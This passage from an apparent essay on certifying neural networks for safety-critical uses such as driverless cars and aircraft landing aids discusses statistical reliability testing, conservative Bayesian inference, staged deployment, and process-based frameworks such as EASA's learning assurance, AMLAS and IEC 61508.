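All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in operation, the runs must be independent, and the testers must have an adequate way to detect any failure. The formulas also assume a constant failure rate, so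 the system and its environment must not change.

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, requires each test case to be selected with exactly the probability it has in real operation. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example of a mismatch, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of event, which supports an upper limit of one failure in 1,000 uses. Only six of the tests cover the rarest kind. If that kind later makes up about 10% of real events instead of 0.2%, the limit rises to one failure in 25 uses, which is 40 times higher.

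This happens because six passes rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above 39% for that kind of event. If the 3,000 tests were images for a sign classifier and six of them showed fog, using the classifier at a foggy airport would have the same effect. Adding 300 tests of the rare kind would bring the limit back to about one in 450, but the developer has to know which kind to add, and distribution shift often involves conditions that nobody had listed.

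A model update can also change the inputs the model receives. Betschinske and colleagues note that an automated vehicle influences the situations it gets into. For example, an update that makes a car more hesitant at junctions may lead to more impatient drivers behind it.

Failures are easy to detect in nuclear plant tests because every simulated incident should shut the reactor down. Testing a camera system requires a person or program to label each image with the right answer. If the labeler misses half of the failures, a test record with no failures supports a limit of only 6/T on the failure rate, instead of 3/T. If the labeler misses an entire type of failure, the record supports no limit on that type. Distribution shift makes failures harder to detect, because the labeler may struggle with the same snow-covered signs as the network.

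Software updates also limit what earlier driving records can show about safety. A recording may show that a car running the old version passed a cyclist safely. If the new version would have braked earlier, the cyclist might have reacted differently, and the recording can't show how that would have ended.

The last condition is that neither the system nor its surroundings change. A retrained network is a different system and can behave differently even if its test score is the same, as the copies of ResNet-50 showed, so its count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. Littlewood and Strigini argue similarly that a bad fix to ordinary software can do unlimited harm, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure. A hundred sign classifiers running day and night would need 125 days without a failure to support a limit of one failure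 in 100,000 hours, so a developer who updates the network every month would never finish the test. Freezing the weights solves this problem, but the results may still not hold if the airport puts up new signs.

### How much detail the records contain

Even records from real driving can mislead if they lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Some logs record which failure happened, while others record only that the monitor failed.

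Salako and Muhammad compared what an assessor can justifiably conclude from each kind of log. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which combines partial prior confidence with test results by assuming the worst case consistent with both. Their assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in ten billion decisions, and needs to be 95% confident of a stated limit after seeing the monitor in use.

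Whether the log recorded the type of failure mattered only once the monitor had failed. In one case, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then failed once. With a log that left out the type of failure, around ten billion further correct decisions restored the assessor's confidence. With the type recorded, it took about ten trillion, a thousand times as many. If the assessor also had no evidence that each type of failure has some minimum probability, no number of correct decisions was enough.

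The vaguer log leads to higher confidence because an unspecified failure counts less against the monitor than a recorded miss. For all the assessor knows, a good monitor might almost never miss a danger, so a recorded miss is far more likely to have come from a bad one. An unspecified failure could have been a false alarm, which a good monitor might occasionally raise. An assessor who applies a cautious method to a vague log can therefore end up dangerously optimistic. To prevent this, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest.

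These are calculations on hypothetical scenarios, not measurements from a fleet, and the size of the gap depends on the assessor's initial beliefs. The calculations also assume that someone has correctly labelled every decision. That is difficult when the monitor intervenes, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake. The results apply only until the next significant software update or change in the environment.

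In the same study, when the assessor had some doubt that the decisions were independent, worst-case confidence first rose with the number of failure-free decisions and later fell towards zero. A very long run without failures can mean either that the monitor is good or that conditions stayed easy.

### Modest targets

Many safety functions don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and direct testing is practical for them. Rushby considers testing feasible for rates down to about one in 10,000. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 failure-free uses, and demonstrating a rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000.

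The nuclear industry already uses statistical testing. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, was tested with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) describes work for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, that measured a digital safety system's failure probability. An automated platform supplied the input signals and checked for the shutdown signal. The UK regulator recommends statistical testing in its assessment guide, according to the University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy*.

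The 3/N rule doesn't depend on how a system works internally, so a neural network that passes 30,000 representative tests gets the same upper limit on its failure rate as a hand-written program that passes them. This is a serious reply to the claim that assurance always requires understanding. The tests must still meet the rule's conditions, which is easier for a reactor with a known list of possible incidents than for a car in a city.

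A target's strictness also depends on how often the system acts. One failure in 10,000 uses is excellent for a shutdown system that a plant needs once a year, but for a network that classifies ten images a second, it means an error about every 17 minutes. Designers can sometimes require less of one component by adding another. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant with a stricter overall target needed separate protection.

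Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object, however, to readers who credit them with a fixed limit such as one in 10,000. What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini add that much faster and cheaper computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible since the 1990s, but that the main doubt then is whether the test equipment and the method for identifying failures can be trusted.

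### Simulation and the search for failures

Developers of driverless cars do much of their testing in simulators. They also deliberately look for failures, for example by simulating a child running out from behind a van at many different speeds and distances. These tests can expose in an afternoon a fault that might take years to appear on the road, without anyone getting hurt, and the developers can then work on fixing it.

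A list of failures from such a search is not a failure rate, because the testers chose the situations for their difficulty. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that the remaining risk is unknown even after the tests have covered every scenario on a list. To calculate it, testers need to know how often each kind of scenario occurs in real driving:

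overall failure probability = Σ (share of real driving in scenario i) × (failure probability in scenario i).

If the child behind the van appears in one of every 100,000 real situations and the car fails in 2% of those cases, the scenario causes one failure per five million situations. If it is actually ten times as common, it causes ten times as many failures. Any scenario missing from the list adds an unknown number of failures.

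Finding more faults doesn't always make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems where many of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of these could prevent fewer failures than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years. They show mathematically that targeted testing does better than ordinary driving when a fault occurs in a rare kind of scenario. Ordinary driving can do better when the fault occurs in a common kind and the targeted tests are spread evenly over many others.

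Simulators add their own error. More runs reduce the effect of chance but not the difference between the simulated world and the real one. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which a car has near misses in 3.4% of 500 road scenarios and 2.25% of 2,000 simulated ones. Doubling the number of simulated runs doesn't bring the two estimates reliably within two percentage points of each other, but improving the simulator does. For failures as rare as one in a million, comparing the two estimates is uninformative, because 500 road scenarios would almost certainly contain no failures and a badly flawed simulator could also show none.

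Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of road testing and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads. One approach they considered especially promising is to measure how close a car comes to a collision and extrapolate from near misses to crashes. Earlier studies had used it to estimate collision rates from far less driving than the 3/T rule requires, and the estimates agreed with traffic statistics. But they depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness, and anyone using the method still has to justify the extrapolation.

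Simulation needs a similar justification. Zhao and colleagues say that matching results alone can't prove a simulator faithful, and that developers also need evidence that its physical models are appropriate and that its builders worked carefully.

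## Why is understanding said to be necessary?

No feasible test could show that an airliner's software fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, yet authorities certify such software, and its record suggests that they are right to. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by what engineers know about the software before they test it. Their report, which they published in 2024 and revised in June 2025, builds on this explanation to argue against relying on trained networks:

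1. A critical system must fail so rarely that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate it.
2. The rest of the confidence has to come from examining how engineers designed and built the system, and finding good reasons to believe that it contains few or no faults.
3. Nobody can examine a trained network in this way, because its weights come from adjustment on examples and the result is opaque.
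4. Nobody can therefore justify a strong claim about how rarely a trained network fails.

They call a claim strong if it puts the failure rate at about one in a billion, modest at one in a million, and weak at one in a thousand. Testing alone can support a weak claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the public will want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which is at least as strict as the limit for airliners. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold improvement was far from enough, because 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster. American drivers cause slightly more than ten deaths per billion miles, and by the 3/T rule, even showing that driverless cars match them would take about 275 million miles without a death.

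In the examination they have in mind, engineers check that the detailed specifications meet the requirements, that the code implements the specifications, and that anything else in the product, such as unused functions in a software library, is harmless. A reviewer can do all this for elevator software by reading. But a runway sign classifier has no detailed specification to check against, and a reviewer cannot read its weights.

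### How confidence in the design supports a prediction

Reading code can reveal faults, meaning mistakes in the design or the program, but a safety limit is about failures. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) connects the two. Engineers checking finished aircraft software expect to find no faults, and finding some would cast serious doubt on how it was developed. The checks are valuable because they raise the probability p that the software has no dangerous faults. DO-178C sets 26 objectives for level D software and 71 for level A, and on this account the extra work raises p.

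Software without dangerous faults never fails dangerously, however long it runs. So if there is a 95% chance that the software has no such faults, there is at least a 95% chance that a whole fleet will get through its lifetime without a catastrophic software failure. The remaining 5% still matters, because faulty software could fail often. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) points out that people would hardly accept a 90% chance of perfect software if, in the other 10% of cases, every flight had a 1% chance of disaster.

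Testing can reduce that risk, and conservative Bayesian inference shows by how much. Suppose a system has passed a test period without failing, and an assessor wants to know the chance that it will survive k more periods of the same length. Let x be the chance that a faulty system survives one period.

- The chance of passing the test is p + (1 − p)x, because a system without faults always passes.
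- The chance of passing the test and then surviving k more periods is p + (1 − p)x^(k+1).
- Dividing the second expression by the first gives the chance of surviving k more periods for a system that has passed.
- Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses whichever value gives the lowest answer.

P(survives k more periods) ≥ min over x of [p + (1 − p)x^(k+1)] / [p + (1 − p)x]

The worst x lies between the extremes. If x were close to 0, almost any faulty system would have failed the test, so passing would nearly prove that there were no faults. If x were close to 1, the faults would hardly ever cause a failure. With p = 0.95 and k = 10, the worst value is about 0.78:

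(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78) = 0.953 / 0.989 ≈ 0.96.

Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the bound still holds when the assessor is unsure which of many values x has. The same calculation for other cases gives these guaranteed chances of survival:

| Prior confidence in no faults | As long as the test | 10 times as long | 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 96% | 95% |
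| 50% | 83% | 60% | 52% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% | 11% |

Assuming the worst is useful because a guess that looks cautious can be dangerously optimistic. Suppose an assessor starts out 50% confident that the software is fault-free and guesses that, if it is faulty, every probability of failure per use is equally likely. After 100 uses without failure, the assessor would be 99% confident of 1,000 more, whereas the worst-case method gives 60%. Under that guess, most faulty systems would fail within a few uses, so 100 successes seem to rule out nearly all of them.

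Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the method as a tenfold rule: with 95% prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. This is true, but almost all of the resulting 96% confidence comes from the prior. Testing reduces the worst-case risk of failure from 5% to only 3.6% over a period ten times as long as the test, though it reduces the risk to 1.3% over a period as long as the test. With little prior confidence, the tenfold rule fails completely.

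### Staged deployment

A billion hours is a whole fleet's lifetime total, and an authority doesn't need to be sure of all of them on the first day. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year. By the tenfold rule, that takes 10,000 hours of testing, which ten units running day and night would complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, the longer record supports a larger fleet in the second, and so on, an approach engineers call bootstrapping. If every stage were ten times as long as the record before it, the fleet would pass a billion hours in the fifth stage.

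Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a fleet can safely grow. To be 95% confident that the next stage of operation will be safe, an assessor needs 93% prior confidence that there are no faults if that stage is ten times as long as the record so far, 82% if it is equally long, and 50% if it is a fifth as long. A less confident developer can therefore still proceed in smaller steps.

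Each step also covers less calendar time if the fleet is growing, because a larger fleet drives the same distance sooner. With 92% prior confidence, a year without accidents supports five more years of operation for a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half if a factory keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate. Doubling production after five years would cut the supported period from 7.2 years to 5.8.

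Small steps don't make up for a low p in the long run. An assessor who starts with a p of 50% can be 95% confident of each short stage, but the guaranteed chance of a very long life without accidents stays close to 50%.

The guarantee is also much weaker at the start than the limit for airliners. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the worst-case chance of a catastrophic failure in the first 100,000 hours is 3.6%, an average of about 360 times the airliner limit of one in a billion per hour. They acknowledge that early users face more risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable at every stage. An authority would still have to decide whether 3.6% is tolerable.

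Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who works on driverless car safety, rejects the approach in *SCSC Talk* (2022), arguing that it exposes other road users to undue risk and that releasing software updates in phases does too. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he adds that testing cars on the road without a driver is itself unsafe.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) shows why with the example of a developer who simulates ten billion miles, using data from 100 million miles of real roads, and then drives ten million test miles without incident. Many kinds of event are each too rare to appear often enough in that data, but together they will happen more than once every 100 million miles. The developer knows of no danger, but the car will first encounter one after it is deployed, when the public is at risk.

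Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts staged deployment when it starts from justified prior confidence. But in the talk, Koopman also rejects versions that start from "probably perfect" software, which is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's own starting point. The dispute matters less for neural networks than it seems to, because Bloomfield and Rushby deny that anyone can have justified prior confidence in a network. Their defence of staged deployment therefore doesn't cover a car whose safety depends on one.

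Koopman proposes building confidence in the safety case instead of counting miles. One way to do this is to use safety performance indicators, which he helped to define and which Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. For example, if the safety case claims that a car stays at least a metre away from pedestrians, the developer counts how often it comes closer. Too many violations show that part of the argument is wrong, possibly before anyone gets hurt.

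### What could justify confidence in a neural network?

Developers usually know that their network makes mistakes, because they have measured how many it makes. If "no faults" means that the network never gives a wrong answer, p is therefore zero and the worst-case formula guarantees nothing. Even for software with a high p, the formula guarantees nothing after a single dangerous failure in use.

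Strigini and Povyakalo use a narrower definition, which counts only faults that could violate a safety requirement. A system could then contain a classifier that often misreads signs and still have no dangerous faults, but the reasons for believing so would have to come from the rest of the system. Bishop and colleagues think a high p is plausible for a simple monitor that stops a factory vehicle in front of a fixed obstacle. They would not claim it for cars in ordinary traffic, where dangerous situations can be too complex for a simple monitor to detect or resolve.

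For ordinary software, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of prior confidence. One is a series of similar products from the same organisation and process that have run for a long time without showing a fault. The other is a checking method known to catch nearly all faults. Both are hard to apply to networks, because networks from the same process can behave differently, as the copies of ResNet-50 did, and checking requires a specification that distinguishes a fault from correct behaviour.

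Accepting a low failure rate instead of "no faults" means that a system may become less safe when some of the inputs it was meant to handle become more common. A system without dangerous faults would stay safe under the same change.

Even so, a low failure rate is a more realistic starting claim for a network. Bishop and colleagues call a system effectively fault-free if its failure rate is low enough to add almost nothing to the risk over the period in question. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants to be 90% confident of the next stage. One test car's accident-free month then supports three more car-months. The approximation works only for about the first million kilometres, after which the developer needs further evidence for a lower rate.

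Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how much such a claim could reduce the driving needed to be 95% confident that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million, more than the 275 million that the 3/T rule requires. By the same formula, starting with 50% confidence would barely reduce the driving needed, and starting with 95% would make it unnecessary.

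The method can also allow for some failures, but it then requires many more miles of driving. If there have been 43 deaths, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 79 billion miles to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, while a standard calculation requires about 5 billion.

Updates also require many more miles of driving. If the old version has driven its 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did. This supports Koopman's complaint about phased updates.

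*CUBICS* (2026) and similar methods break the claim down further. *CUBICS* models a separate failure probability for each kind of situation a learned component may encounter, and updates the confidence in each estimate as evidence arrives. This suits neural networks because their errors often depend on conditions such as fog.

All of these replacements solve the logical problem that a network with known errors can't be free of them. But the assessor still needs a reason to be 80% or 90% confident before the road tests begin. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting that confidence from simulation and from simple safety systems that don't use machine learning. Without enough prior confidence, testing may be futile. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) calculate how much an assessor needs before testing starts.

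### Three objections

Nobody fully understands ordinary software either. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket. Strigini and Povyakalo add that there is no scientific basis for deriving a particular failure rate from a particular set of precautions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) overstate the case for traditional software when they write in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers know "exactly how it works".

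These examples show that p is below 1 for ordinary software and that engineers may not know how far below, but they don't give a value of p for a network. A stronger form of the objection is that a long series of similar products without known faults can justify prior confidence, even if nobody understands why the products work. Understanding may therefore be only one source of confidence, in which case the second premise is too narrow. Developers of networks could in principle build such a record, but they would need many comparable networks, years of unchanged operation and a reason to think that the next network resembles the others.

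The prior confidence is partly a matter of judgement. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people estimate probabilities well when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do. But an expert in critical software sees few products and hardly ever learns their true failure rates. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert provides only one or two numbers instead of a complete set of beliefs, but those numbers largely determine the result.

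Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of flawed requirements, and comparing their answers with service records. Certifiers may also be badly wrong: Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where costly safety assessments failed. Such failures are a good reason to distrust precise values of p for any system, but they don't make networks easier to certify, because experts have even less experience to base an estimate on.

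The third objection is that people may learn to examine networks. Bloomfield and Rushby say the necessary understanding is currently infeasible, so their argument could weaken as tools improve. They mention progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but consider it still some way from what assurance requires.

Finding a group of neurons that responds to fog would help an engineer explain some of a sign classifier's mistakes. A safety case would also need evidence that nothing else in the network could override that response, and that the network had learned no harmful behaviour elsewhere. This is much harder to establish than that the network detects fog. But an interpretability tool could be useful without explaining every weight. If it reliably exposed one serious kind of fault, an assessor would have some reason to raise p.

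### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby take what they call the dependability perspective. They treat a learned component as an untrusted black box and rely on other parts of the system, such as runtime guards, for safety. They contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, which involves trying to assure the network itself through careful training, testing, internal restrictions and automated examination.

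The trustworthiness perspective has a good case. A guard that protects pedestrians has to detect them, which engineers have found difficult without machine learning, so somebody must justify some trust in a network. Developers can also keep much of the traditional discipline by analysing the hazards, writing requirements, and collecting training data that covers both. This evidence may be too weak to support a one-in-a-billion claim by itself, but it can support a modest one. Better perception can also detect danger earlier than a simple emergency brake and allow a gentler response.

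Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) they write that both perspectives have merit and might be worth combining. But they object that people who work on trustworthiness often don't assess realistically what harm a failure could do or how much confidence is needed to rule it out. In 2025 they were more critical, writing that attempts to make AI trustworthy typically provide "little credible assurance" and that engineers should concentrate on using AI safely.

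They still describe a spectrum between the two perspectives, based on how much credit designers give to evidence about the network itself. A driverless car that has to recognise pedestrians can't easily be at the pure dependability end, so its assessors have to decide how much credit to give careful training and testing.

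## Can a controlled development process make up for missing understanding?

Authorities certify airliner software largely because it was developed carefully, and that software has a good safety record. Supporters of learning assurance argue that an equally strict process for data and training could justify confidence in a neural network too.

Their argument is strongest for human mistakes. Someone may mark a runway in the wrong place on a training image, or let test images slip into the training set. An inspector can find such mistakes without interpreting the network's weights. The methods that catch errors in ordinary software, such as version control and checks by people outside the development team, work on data too. An inspector can review everything that went into a trained network, even though Bloomfield and Rushby are right that nobody can review the network itself the way a reviewer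 reads code. Software was once unfamiliar too. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, recall that engineers turned to safety cases when software spread quickly into safety-related products, and they propose doing the same for machine learning.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the system's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not law, extends the V into a W. The developer verifies the network once after training, at the middle peak of the W, and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

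EASA illustrates the process with a landing aid from the company Daedalean. A camera on the nose of a small aircraft takes pictures in daylight and good visibility, and a neural network finds the four corners of the runway in each 512 by 512 pixel image. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach. The system only gives advice, but a failure could contribute to a hazardous situation. For an airliner, the limit for that class of failure is about one per ten million flight hours.

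The developer starts by writing requirements for what the network must do and in what conditions. For the landing aid, the conditions include altitude, distance to the runway, sideways deviation, angle of approach, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image. Other requirements cover the data, such as how accurate the labels must be. Experts review the list, but they can't show that it contains everything that matters. A straight road beside the airfield might look like a second runway, and none of the eight conditions covers it. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible image background.

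Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives developers no further guidance on defining these conditions. They propose a standard table format and a procedure for filling it in. When they tried it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, they got a more detailed operational design domain than others had defined for the same use. Two developers who follow EASA's guidance could therefore define different domains, and each could call its data complete.

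**Data.** For the landing aid, people marked the runway corners by hand, and reviewers checked a statistical sample of their work. Separate groups prepared the training and test data. The developers had no access to the test images, which nobody labelled until the test phase. The split between training and test data took account of which runway each image showed, so that the test included some runways the network had not trained on. These steps are good evidence against leaks and labelling errors.

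Completeness is harder to show. One method EASA suggests is to divide the operational design domain into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and count the images in each box. Splitting each of the eight conditions into ten ranges would produce 100 million boxes. Developers also seldom have reliable data on how often each condition occurs in service. EASA therefore expects them to combine several methods and rely heavily on expert judgement.

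**Training.** The developer documents the network's layout, training algorithm and required performance. The network must not keep learning in service. EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", but concedes that bounds based on a network's complexity are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. It accepts bounds calculated from a large test set instead, so in practice the requirement calls for more testing rather than theory.

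Daedalean's engineers trained the network several times on slightly different data and checked that the scores stayed similar. This guards against a network that performs well only because of a few images that happened to be in its training data. It doesn't show that the trained networks behave alike in unusual conditions, since the 50 copies of ResNet-50 also had almost equal scores but behaved differently in such conditions.

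After training, the developer verifies the network by measuring its performance on the test set, adding small disturbances such as sensor noise, and trying difficult cases such as snow, inputs from outside the domain and deliberately misleading images. If poor results lead the developer to improve the training data, the test set may no longer count as independent, and the developer may need a new one.

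For the landing aid, the engineers measured errors over sequences of images and calculated how an error in locating a runway corner would affect the aircraft's estimated position. To study robustness, they mapped which parts of an image most influenced the network's output. Such a map can reveal that the network relies on a building next to the runway, which would be dangerous at any other airport, but it doesn't measure how often the network fails in haze.

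**Implementation.** Engineers freeze the weights and convert the network for the aircraft's computer, which may mean storing its numbers less precisely. They then have to show that the conversion didn't make the network worse, for example by repeating the tests. The usual software rules apply to the program that runs the network, but existing hardware guidance doesn't cover graphics processors, the chips that most networks run on. Daedalean ran out of time for this step and used uncertified commercial hardware in its test flights, so the example offers a plan for implementation but no evidence.

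In the final step, **verification of the verification**, someone checks that all the earlier checks were complete. This replaces the coverage measurement used for ordinary code. EASA wants test results for every pair of conditions in the domain. Eight conditions, each divided into ten ranges, give 2,800 pairwise combinations, which is a practical number to test. But a network might handle any two of low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach, and still fail when all three occur together.

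The analogy with code can be awkward for ready-made networks. EASA wants a developer who buys one to identify the functions that the product won't use and deactivate them. A programmer can delete an unused function, but in a network the same weights contribute to many functions, so it is unclear what the developer would switch off.

EASA doesn't claim its example is complete, and says a real assessment would need a full set of written requirements. It still considers the landing aid able to meet all the learning assurance objectives without an extra layer of protection. But meeting them wouldn't show that the system causes a hazardous failure less than once in ten million hours. Testing is the only step that measures a failure rate, and by the 3/T rule, showing this rate would take 30 million hours of testing without a failure.

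### AMLAS and the safety argument

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method developed by a group at the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety claim and the requirements, data, training, verification and deployment of a learned component. Much of the work is the same as in the W-shaped process. The main difference is that the developer must also build a safety case for the component, using a template for each stage.

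In AMLAS, the developer has to claim that the labels are accurate enough to meet the safety requirements, cite the evidence, and state the assumptions and the reasons why the evidence is sufficient. A reviewer can then challenge those reasons. With a checklist, the developer could truthfully tick "labels checked" after a careless check. The AMLAS templates use a standard diagram format, Goal Structuring Notation, to break each claim into narrower claims until evidence can support them directly.

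Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a driverless car that has to detect stop signs. They start from the car's braking distance and the number of camera images it will get of each sign, and arrive at three requirements for the detector:

- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it.
- The chance of seeing a stop sign that isn't there must be below 1% per image.
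- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The developers then translate these requirements into a form that suits machine learning, in this case a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position. The template requires a justification at this point, and Paterson and colleagues say that the developers must show that a detector with this score meets all three requirements. A good reviewer would look closely at this justification, because a detector can do badly on one requirement and still score well overall if it does well on the others.

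If testers pool the images of all signs, a detector can meet the 95% figure even if it always detects nineteen signs and never detects the twentieth. The car gets many images of each sign, but that doesn't help if dirt on the sign or low sun spoils all of them. Writing out the argument doesn't solve this problem, but it gives the reviewer a specific claim to challenge.

The same happens with the data. The example car will drive in Britain, but its training images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The developers have to remove signs that Britain doesn't use and argue that the cameras are similar enough. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add artificial ones, so the argument depends on the artificial rain being realistic.

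The developers also have to show that the detector works across a table of conditions, with four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. That makes 1,728 combinations, though some may be impossible in practice. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% in every combination, they would need about 300 independent images per combination without a false alarm, or roughly half a million images in total. This is a lot of work but feasible. Showing that the rate is below one in a million per image would take 10,000 times as many images.

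In AMLAS, verifiers deliberately try to make the model fail. They are independent of the development team and collect realistic images likely to cause errors, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. They might also find the fog density at which the detector stops meeting its requirement and argue that the car will not normally encounter fog that thick. Paterson and colleagues accept that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems.

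AMLAS makes weak reasoning easier to find than a checklist does, but it can't supply a strong reason when nobody has one. If the developers write that their images are "sufficiently representative", how far that claim can be trusted depends on the evidence for it and on how well the reviewer questions it.

### What the general safety standards allow

Outside aviation, many industries follow IEC 61508, which also controls software largely through its development process. Mariani explained in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2023) that there was little guidance on specifying, designing and verifying safe AI systems, or on using AI in functions that affect safety. The standards bodies ISO and IEC responded with a technical report, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. It covers AI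 inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI controller, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. For class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further methods that would make up the difference. For class III, they can't identify such methods. Under this scheme, the dispute about deep learning becomes a practical question of whether anyone has a set of methods that would reduce the risk from a particular network far enough.

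The next edition of IEC 61508 will build on these classes. According to the draft published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard will apply on its own to class I software, and with added requirements from a new document, TS 22440, to class II software. The draft has no similar provision for class III. A developer could therefore use some learned components under IEC 61508, but would first have to show that suitable methods exist.

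Neither document was finished in mid-2026. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still current in June, when IEC registered the final text of one part, which defines the classes, for formal approval. Under an earlier IEC schedule, voting on another part was due to close in November. TS 22440 was further behind. ISO/IEC registered the project for its first part, which contains the requirements, in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026. BSI describes the series as covering all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning.

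### How much a good record proves

A process can also earn trust through its results. If every product from a process has turned out safe, the next one probably will too. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong this argument is. Suppose each project that follows the process has the same unknown chance p of success, where success means that the product meets its reliability requirement. An observer who starts with no knowledge treats every value of p as equally plausible. After n successes in n projects, the updated belief gives each value of p a weight of (n + 1)pⁿ. Averaging over all the values gives the chance that the next project succeeds:

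P(next succeeds) = ∫ p × (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2), with p running from 0 to 1.

An authority that approves a process will have to rely on it for many products. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next ten projects all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 11).

| Successes so far, with no failures | Chance that the next project succeeds | Chance that the next ten all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
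| 3 | 80% | 29% |
| 8 | 90% | 47% |
| 18 | 95% | 66% |
| 98 | 99% | 91% |

The first row shows that the starting belief is generous, because it gives an untried process even odds of meeting any target, including one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini themselves think the assumptions are probably optimistic, mainly because successive projects are rarely as similar as the formula requires. They ask whether building software that lands an aircraft is similar to building software that moves its control surfaces, and point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure that similarity.

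Learned components raise the same problem. A developer might build a network for one vehicle by starting from a network trained for another, as Paterson and colleagues do in their example with a network from a driverless truck. This makes the two products more similar, but they may also share a hidden weakness, so their successes are no longer independent evidence.

Process evidence can still be useful under the formula. Eighteen successes would justify the 95% prior confidence that Bloomfield and Rushby use in their example, if each success meant a product without dangerous faults. Conventional aviation software has had decades to build up such a record. Learning assurance has hardly begun, and the older record can't be used to support it unless someone shows that training a network is similar enough to writing a program.

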